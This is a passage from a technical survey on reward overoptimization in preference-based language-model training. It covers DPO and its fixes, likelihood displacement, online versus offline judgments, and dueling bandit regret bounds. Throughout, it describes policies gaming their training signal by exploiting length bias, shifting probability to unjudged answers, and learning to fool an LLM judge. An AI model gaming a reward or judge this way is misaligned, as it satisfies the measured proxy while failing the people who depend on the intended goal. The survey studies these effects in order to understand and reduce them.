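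Rafailov and colleagues found no training statistic that predicts the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in identifying the preferred answer had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss predicted the win rate no better than the proxy score does in standard RLHF.

The study had no gold labels, so GPT-4's own biases may have shaped the hump. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, in which a gold reward model both labeled the comparisons and scored the results. DPO with weak regularization still peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, so wrong labels or a mismatched evaluator can't be the whole explanation.

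### Length, and what correcting for it does

Length is the easiest habit to measure. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer during training, even after their win rate stopped improving. To see how well length explains the implicit reward, they fitted a straight line that predicts the reward from length alone.

Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it also explained more when the KL budget was small. The team hypothesizes that a policy with limited capacity, or limited room to move, relies on the simplest feature that separates winners from losers. A tight KL constraint is therefore an imperfect remedy, because it limits how far the policy moves but may cause more of that movement to go into length.

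A version of DPO that penalizes length, tested on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, did better on win rates that correct for length. But it still overoptimized, possibly more than standard DPO, and did worse than standard DPO at low divergence. Length was therefore only one of the things the policy was exploiting.

### Answers that the comparisons leave free

This can happen with one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose the reference policy gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability. The dataset has two judgments comparing answers 1 and 2, one in favor of each. Nobody has judged answer 3.

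The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of answers 1 and 2 are equal, which here means the policy gives them equal probability. The loss places no other condition on the policy. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) therefore fit the data equally well, although the second policy almost always gives answer 3, which no one has evaluated.

The contradictory labels only ensure that the minimum is at a finite gap. With a single judgment in favor of answer 1, the loss is still the same at (0.8, 0.08, 0.12) as at (0.1, 0.01, 0.89), because answer 1 is ten times as likely as answer 2 in both cases. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the loss leaves the policy largely undetermined.

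The comparisons don't determine a separate reward model's score for answer 3 either. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the probability and $\beta = 0.1$, then (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) is the best policy for a reward model that scores answer 3 only 0.46 points above the others. In both methods, a small error on an answer that the comparisons don't cover can move almost all the probability to that answer.

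But standard RLHF has a safeguard that DPO lacks. Its second stage computes the KL penalty on samples from the current policy, so it penalizes a policy that shifts toward answer 3. DPO evaluates its loss only on recorded answers. Nguyen and colleagues analyze this difference by expanding the DPO loss around the starting policy. One term is a squared penalty whose gradient matches that of the KL penalty if the pairs come from the current policy. With recorded pairs, the gradients stop matching as the policy moves away from its starting point, and the squared penalty can lower the probability of both winning and losing answers.

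Rafailov and colleagues used a toy problem to test whether training moves probability to unjudged answers. They built a small decision tree with three choices at each step, recorded one preference between two paths, and trained a small recurrent network with each of the three methods. All three moved substantial probability to some paths outside the data, and both recorded paths became less likely.

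### When the preferred answer loses probability

The same thing happens in language models. A DPO step widens the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected answers, but both can become less likely if the rejected answer's log probability falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred answers while the training loss improves. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the fall on both training and test data.

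Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to other good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They tested a very simple case, using DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked it to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. The figures below show the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

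| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Harmful tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability moved to variants of "yes", such as the lowercase form, so the large fall was harmless. The harmful cases occur when the two answers mean nearly the same thing.

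Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A language model picks its next token by comparing an internal vector with one stored vector per token. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the winner's stored vector minus the loser's. If the two stored vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including the part that means "no", and what remains can point toward tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings.

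For longer answers, the relevant measure is how similar the model's internal states are while it processes the two answers. The score is $\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of those states over the winner and the loser. Pairs with a high score contribute most to displacement.

In a practical example, Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answers. This counts as reward hacking by the definition used here, since the training signal improved while performance on the intended goal got worse. It is an unusual case because the harmful answers got their high score from the policy's own implicit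 reward, not from a judge or a separate reward model.

Some displacement is normal because developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first. This gives those answers an unusually high starting probability, which almost any movement away from the reference policy lowers. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this fall and found the familiar pattern of quality improving at first and declining later. A falling probability for preferred answers is therefore not a reliable warning sign by itself.

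### Stronger regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that much of the reward hacking in DPO is avoidable because DPO uses its data poorly, which they blame on the KL penalty. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, which is far too high for an answer that the data may not include.

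The alternative, chi-squared preference optimization, adds a penalty on the average of the probability ratio $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's outputs. This limits the factor to roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, or 11 in the same example. In code, it is nearly a one-line change to DPO that replaces $\log z$ in the loss with $z + \log z$.

An example adapted from theirs shows the effect. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, once in 200 times, and a bad answer, worth 0, just as often. The rest of its answers are also worth 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. In that case, the data can't distinguish the true rewards from a version in which the rewards of the two rare answers are swapped. Suppose the method settles on the swapped version.

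At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO then gives the bad answer 60% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.255 under the reference policy to 0.20. With the same mistaken rewards, chi-squared preference optimization gives the bad answer 3% of the time and the decent one 93%, for an average true reward of 0.47. It makes good use of the answers the data cover, though it can't find the excellent answer from this data.

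The general guarantee has the same character. Let $C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$ measure how poorly the reference policy covers a policy $\pi$. It is 2 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives half the time, and 200 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives once in 200 times. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the new method falls short of any chosen policy $\pi^\star$ by at most about

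$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can represent and $V_{\max}$ limits the implicit reward gaps. The bound depends only on how well the data cover $\pi^\star$. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent, however bad that policy is.

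The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the recorded answers, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network can represent the best regularized policy. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method working from a fixed dataset can have such a guarantee. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is large when rewards span a wide range, so the result is more useful for showing how errors grow than for predicting their size.

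They tested the method on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o judged the win rates:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the two methods perform about equally. The chi-squared method helps by avoiding collapse when regularization is weak or training is long. It still lost more than eight points between two and four passes at $\beta = 0.05$, so it reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

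### Reweighting the old comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on each recorded pair by an importance weight, the winner's probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ times the loser's. Pairs that the current policy is likely to generate count more, and pairs it has become less likely to generate count less. They prove that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss that DPO would have on freshly generated and judged pairs. The proof requires the reference policy and the current policy to be able to produce the same set of answers. In practice, the team caps the weights because a few huge ones could otherwise dominate training.

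Reweighting can't add comparisons that nobody made. In the three-answer case, if the policy starts from equal probabilities and moves to (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the weight on the recorded pair is about 0.001, so the data would hardly affect the policy any more. Nguyen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the weights shrink as the policy drifts away from the recorded answers, and training more or less stops by itself.

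The importance-weighted version worked well in its paper's tests with gold labels. At $\beta = 0.01$, it stayed level or improved at a much lower KL divergence, while DPO and most of the other repaired versions, except the chi-squared method, declined. The results on other benchmarks were closer. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the importance-weighted version's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for the chi-squared method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, the chi-squared method scored slightly higher, at 6.85% against 6.33% for the importance-weighted version.

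### When the recorded answers come from other models

Developers often train on answers that other models wrote. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see. The guarantee for the chi-squared method doesn't apply in that case, because it requires the answers to come from the reference policy.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the data distribution. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a lightweight DPO-style policy on each. To answer a prompt, it puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each answer, and renormalizes. An unjudged answer therefore stays rare if one policy has drifted toward it but the others haven't.

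They prove a bound that, like Huang and colleagues' bound, depends only on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison. However, the proof is for the tabular case, in which the method learns about each prompt and answer separately. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model. They stress that extending the result to realistic networks is an open problem.

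In experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped significantly, while the ensemble's rose and leveled off once it had two or three members. At their best checkpoints, the ensemble's win rate was 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the chi-squared method and 69.7% and 72.4% for DPO with an added fine-tuning term. The DPO checkpoint with the best validation loss wasn't the best policy, so early stopping isn't an easy substitute.

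These large-scale results come from a faster version that combines the policies one token at a time, which only approximates the rule in the proof. The method also requires running all the policies to generate each answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further.

All of these fixes discourage the policy from giving answers that the data don't support, and developers can do the same with a separate reward model. None of them corrects a bias in the judgments, such as a preference for longer answers, which every policy in an ensemble would learn from its own share of the data.

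### Which route makes better use of the data

If DPO fits a reward model anyway, the remaining question is whether it fits a better or a worse one. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two routes in a simplified setting. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the log probabilities of the policy are, up to normalization, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out the cost of the KL penalty itself, the shortfalls from the best policy scale as

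$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

A small $\beta$ inflates DPO's error, and a large one keeps the policy too close to the reference. The best $\beta$ is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives DPO an error of about the same size. Which method has the smaller error then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. With a million comparisons, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the error is about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues also note that language models usually have more parameters than there are comparisons to train on. In that case, their bounds favor RLHF even when the reward and the policy have the same number of features.

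DPO has the advantage if no weighted sum of the reward features matches the true reward. RLHF then has an error that more data can't remove, while DPO can shrink its error by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow. This assumes that the policy can represent the best regularized behavior even though the reward model can't represent the reward, which already favors DPO. Both methods' error bounds also contain factors that grow when the data cover the features poorly. Poor coverage is the main condition for overoptimization, and the analysis includes no remedy for it, so the results are more informative about average efficiency than about hacking.

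The reward model is usually a copy of the policy network, so it isn't obviously simpler than the policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the two networks can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum, regardless of the amount or coverage of the data. Under these conditions, dropping the separate reward model can't reduce reward hacking.

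In the published studies that Swamy and colleagues review, two-stage training with fresh outputs consistently beats training on a fixed dataset. This is puzzling given the theorem, and given that a reward model can't add information that the recorded comparisons lack. Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on the summarization task to find out why, using the same optimizer for both methods. They found evidence that none of three explanations fully accounts for the gap: better regularization toward the reference policy, a computational benefit from sampling the current policy, and the wider range of data that can be used to train a reward model.

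The best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. Even a large network may therefore learn a simple scoring rule from the data more easily than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple scoring rules, a much smaller set, while DPO has to find the policy directly.

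If this is right, the separate reward model is useful because it is simple, and removing it loses that benefit. But a reward model can also learn a simple rule that is wrong, such as preferring longer responses, and higher average quality doesn't imply less hacking.

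## Collecting new judgments on the policy's own outputs

Premise 3 requires judgments of whatever the policy comes to produce, which a live judge can supply but a fixed file of comparisons lacks. In experiments, policies trained on fresh judgments usually end up better than those trained on a fixed file, and they start to decline later, if at all. But reward models also improve when developers refit them to fresh judgments, so most of the improvement seems to come from the fresh judgments and not from dropping the reward model.

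### Distribution shift and coverage

A policy trained on recorded comparisons learns from outputs that differ from the ones it produces. Guo and colleagues identify two causes of this distribution shift. The recorded answers often come from a different model, so there is a gap before training starts. Training on the comparisons then changes the policy, which widens the gap. They checked for the initial gap with GPT-2 Large, which gave clearly lower probabilities to summaries from PaLM 2-S than to its own. Fine-tuning the policy on the recorded answers narrows the initial gap but doesn't stop training on the comparisons from widening it.

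Huang and colleagues used an average probability ratio to measure how well recorded data cover a policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all answers, assuming that the reference policy generated the recorded ones. If this maximum is small, every answer the policy is likely to produce had a fair chance of getting into the data.

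The following example adapts one of theirs. Answer A is good, B is acceptable and C is false, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Answer | Reference policy | Best policy | Policy with small errors | Errors policy ÷ reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.499 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 393 |

With 100 recorded comparisons, there is an 82% chance that none include C. The policy with small errors sets the implicit rewards of A and B too low by only 0.05 each. As in the earlier three-answer case, comparisons between A and B can't reveal the error, and the probability taken from A and B goes to C. The data cover the best policy well, with a largest ratio of 1.6, but provide almost no information about the policy with small errors.

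Only about one in 500 pairs sampled from the reference policy compares C with another answer. When developers sample from the policy that has drifted toward C, nearly half the pairs do. Because the drift makes these comparisons common, new judgments can correct it, as long as the judge recognizes that C is false.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee unless the reference policy covers every policy the network can represent. Standard RLHF needs the reference to cover only policies within some KL divergence of it, because RLHF computes the KL penalty on current samples and developers can cap the reward model's scores. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence can't exceed 20. This limit is loose, since the bad policy in the table has a divergence of only 2.2. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026)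 also treats coverage as a separate assumption that a KL constraint doesn't ensure.

Fresh outputs can provide some of the benefit even if nobody judges them. Song and colleagues' hybrid method applies the DPO loss to recorded comparisons and computes a KL penalty on fresh, unjudged samples from the current policy. On the Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Any comparison that credits a live judge with the whole improvement may therefore overstate the judge's effect.

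### One round of online DPO

In each round of Guo and colleagues' online method, the judge reads the policy's two new answers along with written criteria and gives a probability that each is better. It does this once with the answers in each order, because judges tend to favor an answer for its position. The answer with the higher average probability is the winner, and the policy takes one training step on the DPO loss for that pair.

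The training step is an ordinary DPO step on a new pair. It treats the answers and the verdict as fixed, although both depend on the policy. In the example above, suppose the drifted policy samples A and C, and the judge picks A. C's implicit reward is 0.60 higher than A's, so the pair gets a weight of 0.65, more than the 0.5 it would get at the start of training. The step then makes C less likely relative to A. If the judge picked C, the step would worsen the problem by making C even more likely relative to A.

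The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L, with 128 prompts per training step. Offline DPO used recorded human judgments instead. On the Reddit summarization task, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it after step 4,000 and was still improving at step 12,000, where the plotted run ends. These win rates are based on judgments by Gemini Pro, which was not used in training, and PaLM 2-L's judgments showed the same pattern. The paper does not identify a turning point for the two reward-model methods it used for reference.

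Human raters also preferred the online version:

| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Offline DPO wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The online versions of IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions by similar or larger margins on summarization, so the advantage isn't specific to DPO's loss. Raters also compared online DPO with offline DPO, standard RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which fits a reward model to a language model's judgments. They chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time and each other method's summary no more than 7% of the time. Online DPO produced longer answers, which raters tend to like, but it also scored higher among answers of similar length.

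These comparisons changed both the judge and the freshness of the judgments, and the results depended heavily on the judge. Online DPO won only 35.8% of comparisons against offline DPO with PaLM 2-XS as judge, which is the same size as the policy, 46.7% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 82.1% with PaLM 2-L. Human raters scored the policy trained with PaLM 2-XS nearly as high as offline DPO, at 3.41 out of 5 against 3.46. By either measure, new judgments from the smallest judge worked no better than the older human judgments used for offline DPO.

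Another test held the training method fixed. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO using RLAIF's frozen reward model to pick the winners. The resulting policy beat RLAIF, but won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained with the live judge. They attribute the difference to the reward model becoming less accurate as the policy's outputs changed. That is plausible, but a reward model fitted to a judge's verdicts can also be a poor copy of the judge from the start, and this test doesn't separate the two explanations.

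### New outputs with old judgments

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of algorithm in a simulation like the original overoptimization study. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabeled four public datasets of comparisons. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter policy on those labels with the IPO loss. The online version applied the same loss to the current policy's outputs, with a preference model picking the winners. That model was fitted to the same labels and stayed fixed during training, so the policy trained on new outputs without any new judgments from the gold model.

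Win rates rose and then fell with KL divergence in both versions. The online version generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with smaller differences on two of them. This is the same puzzling gap that Swamy and colleagues later studied. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online data cover more outputs | Save all the online run's data, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
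| The recorded answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Preference models classify pairs better than policies do | Compare each policy's classification accuracy with its win rate | Preference models were more accurate, but accuracy didn't predict win rates |
| The loss compares winners with losers | Train only on the winners | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
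| The policies are too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training offline on the saved data in their original order reproduces the online run, because each step uses the same pairs. Shuffling changes only the order of the pairs, yet it removed most of online training's advantage. A little shuffling did no harm, so the outputs need to be recent but not brand new. When training used only the winning answers, though, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. Timing may therefore matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of the losing answer.

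On-policy sampling was the only explanation left. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' emphasis on coverage because the two papers use the word differently. For Tang and colleagues, good coverage means the dataset contains the right outputs. In Song and colleagues' theory, RLHF's advantage comes from penalizing divergence on the policy's current outputs, which a shuffled dataset doesn't allow.

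Fresh outputs raised the online version's peak, but the more important result for premise 3 is that it still overoptimized. The frozen preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the recorded answers, and fresh outputs couldn't correct its errors. Tang and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy a partial explanation for the decline.

### How fresh the outputs need to be

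In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the training answers gets the policy's latest weights. They call any schedule between never and every step semi-online. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on math and chat. For math, a program picked winners by checking final answers against the known solution. For chat, a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed each pair. The chat results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as judge.

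| Updates to the answer-writing model | Math500 accuracy | Chat win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

On math, even answers up to 100 steps old were good enough. The math runs also give the clearest evidence here that fresh answers help, because the offline and online versions used the same loss and the same reliable judge.

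The chat runs gained more, but the policy also exploited the reward model's preference for length. Its answers generally grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score, and the win rates above also correct for length. The large gain and the exploitation happened in the same runs, so a higher win rate doesn't show that hacking has stopped.

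Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theory of why periodic updates work well. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy covers the best policy better than the starting policy did. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, on-policy DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while in the worst case any method that samples only from the starting policy needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. Both multiply the same coverage term, which can be exponentially large if the starting policy is poor. The proof also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simple class of policies and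 the correctness part of premise 3, that the judge's verdicts follow the true preferences.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as math, and make little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat results suggest a larger benefit on open-ended tasks. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) finds that the most useful kind of data changes during training, which could explain some of the disagreement.

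### Separating freshness from the reward model

Moving from standard RLHF to online DPO with a live judge both removes the reward model and replaces old judgments with new ones. Other studies change only one of these. In the table, "old" means that people or models gave all the judgments before the policy started training, even if a frozen model later scored the policy's new outputs. The reward-model column includes frozen pairwise preference models because they are also fitted to judgments.

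| Judgments | No separate reward model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Offline DPO in Guo and colleagues; the hybrid method in Song and colleagues | Standard RLHF; online runs in Tang and colleagues; chat runs in Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Fresh | Online DPO in Guo and colleagues; online math runs in Lanchantin and colleagues | Iterated RLHF in Wolf and colleagues; the online method of Asghari and colleagues, described below |

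Collecting new judgments on the policy's own outputs helps both with and without a reward model. It raised math accuracy from 53.7% to 58.7% without one. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, which used a reward model, it reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also kept the reward model, but updated it and the policy as new judgments arrived. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, they matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. This result can't be attributed to fresh judgments alone, because their method also models the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose informative comparisons.

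Removing the reward model doesn't help when the judgments are old, because offline DPO generally does worse than methods that use a frozen model to judge new outputs.

None of these studies compares a live judge with a reward model that developers keep refitting to the same number of verdicts from that judge. Guo and colleagues used a frozen reward model, so their test changed both the freshness of the judgments and the use of a reward model. They considered retraining the reward model along the way but decided against it because of the cost and complexity. The evidence therefore supports using fresh judgments, but it doesn't show whether dropping the reward model adds anything once the judgments are fresh.

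### What fresh judgments cost

Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or roughly 256,000 samples, to visibly change the policy's behavior. At one minute per judgment, one full-time rater would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years, to judge that many. The full run of 12,000 steps would take six times as long.

Semi-online training makes judgments easier to collect but doesn't reduce how many are needed. Developers can gather a whole batch while the answer-writing model stays fixed, so training doesn't have to wait for each verdict. Asghari and colleagues' result suggests that choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number needed. They extrapolate that a million judgments collected their way would match a billion collected offline, but their experiments were far smaller.

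Developers usually save money by using a language model as the judge. It is cheap enough to query at every step, and they can change what it rewards by editing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer very short answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, but human ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26. Open-weight models can also serve as judges. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) regenerated training pairs from the current policy in three rounds. With open-weight judges, one policy improved 62% as much as it did with GPT-4o as the judge, and another improved 82% as much. These results come from single runs, and GPT-4o was also the evaluator, so it may have favored the policies it had helped train.

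A strong judge can also make online training look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the gains from reinforcement learning with AI feedback came almost entirely from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the original demonstrations. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers worked better than the AI-feedback methods they tested. A policy trained against a language-model judge for long enough may also learn to fool it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models prompted to judge math answers without examples are easy to exploit.

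## What dueling bandit regret bounds guarantee

Premise 4 is that comparisons alone can lead to the best option and that the number of comparisons needed is practical. Researchers have proved versions of the first part for dueling bandits, a simplified problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Many of these proofs don't require a reward model. But the usual bounds measure success by the same preferences that produce the verdicts, so they can't rule out reward hacking when the judge prefers the wrong thing.

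### From slot machines to duels

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys the ordinary version, in which a player faces $K$ machines with unknown average payoffs. Each round, the player picks one machine and sees what it pays. The player has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying others that might be better. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with playing the best machine every time. One standard method always plays the machine with the highest plausible average payoff, and its expected regret over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$.

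The case for replacing a proxy score with comparisons is older than RLHF. Yue and Joachims (2009) introduced the version of the bandit problem that uses comparisons in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Developers usually tuned search engines to a numerical measure computed from relevance labels and hoped that it tracked what users wanted. Yue and Joachims proposed using clicks instead, since clicks on a page that mixes the results of two ranking methods indicate which method users prefer. According to Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, an earlier study had found that none of the absolute usage measures it covered reliably predicted search quality, while paired comparisons gave more accurate estimates.

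In each round $t$, the algorithm chooses two options $a_t$ and $b_t$ and learns only which one won. Write $\Delta(a,b) = P(a \succ b) - \tfrac12$ for the gap between two options, and $a^*$ for the best option. The regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Delta(a^*, a_t) + \Delta(a^*, b_t)\big].$$

If the best option would beat one of the chosen options 62% of the time and the other 73% of the time, the round adds $0.12 + 0.23 = 0.35$ to the regret. Choosing the best option for both sides adds no regret, but it also provides no information, because each side is equally likely to win.

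Regret counts both options in each comparison because search users see results from both. When developers train a language model, often only the judge sees the outputs, so the quality of the final policy matters more than the quality of the outputs during training. Regret bounds are still informative, because if total regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero, and a typical late choice is nearly as good as the best one.

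### What the assumptions forbid

Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, study a finite list of $K$ options and make three assumptions about the gaps:

- There is a total order, a ranking in which every option beats each lower one more than half the time. This forbids cyclic preferences.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires $\Delta(i,k) \ge \max\{\Delta(i,j), \Delta(j,k)\}$ when $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$. This forbids the top option from beating the bottom one by less than it beats the middle one, or by less than the middle one beats the bottom one.
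- The stochastic triangle inequality requires $\Delta(i,k) \le \Delta(i,j) + \Delta(j,k)$. This forbids a large gap between top and bottom when both of the steps between them are small.

If A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, these assumptions require A to beat C between 62% and 74% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 73%, and it always satisfies all three assumptions.

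Real preferences don't always satisfy the transitivity and triangle conditions. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2018) reproduces win rates for six ranking methods, estimated from a working search engine. Method A beat B 55% of the time and B beat D 56% of the time, but A beat D only 54% of the time, less than the 56% that the transitivity condition requires. A also beat C 55% of the time and C beat E 51% of the time, but A beat E 61% of the time, more than the 56% that the triangle condition allows. These are estimates, so noise may explain some of the violations. A was still the best method, since it beat all the others.

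*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) classifies the field's methods mainly by their assumptions about pairwise preferences, such as whether they put the options in a total order. Without a total order, there may be no single best option, and researchers need another definition of "best", such as the option most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival.

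### Finding the best of a few options

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, starts with a randomly chosen candidate and compares it with each remaining option in turn. After $n$ comparisons with a given rival, the candidate's share of wins has a margin of error of $\sqrt{\log(TK^2)/n}$. If the share is above one half by more than this margin, the algorithm drops the rival. If it is below one half by more than the margin, the rival replaces the candidate and the counts reset to zero. When only one option remains, the algorithm compares it with itself in every remaining round.

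Suppose three answers A, B and C have qualities 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. A then beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62%, and A beats C 73%. The algorithm runs for 10,000 rounds and happens to start with C, the worst answer. For simplicity, assume every share of wins equals its expected value.

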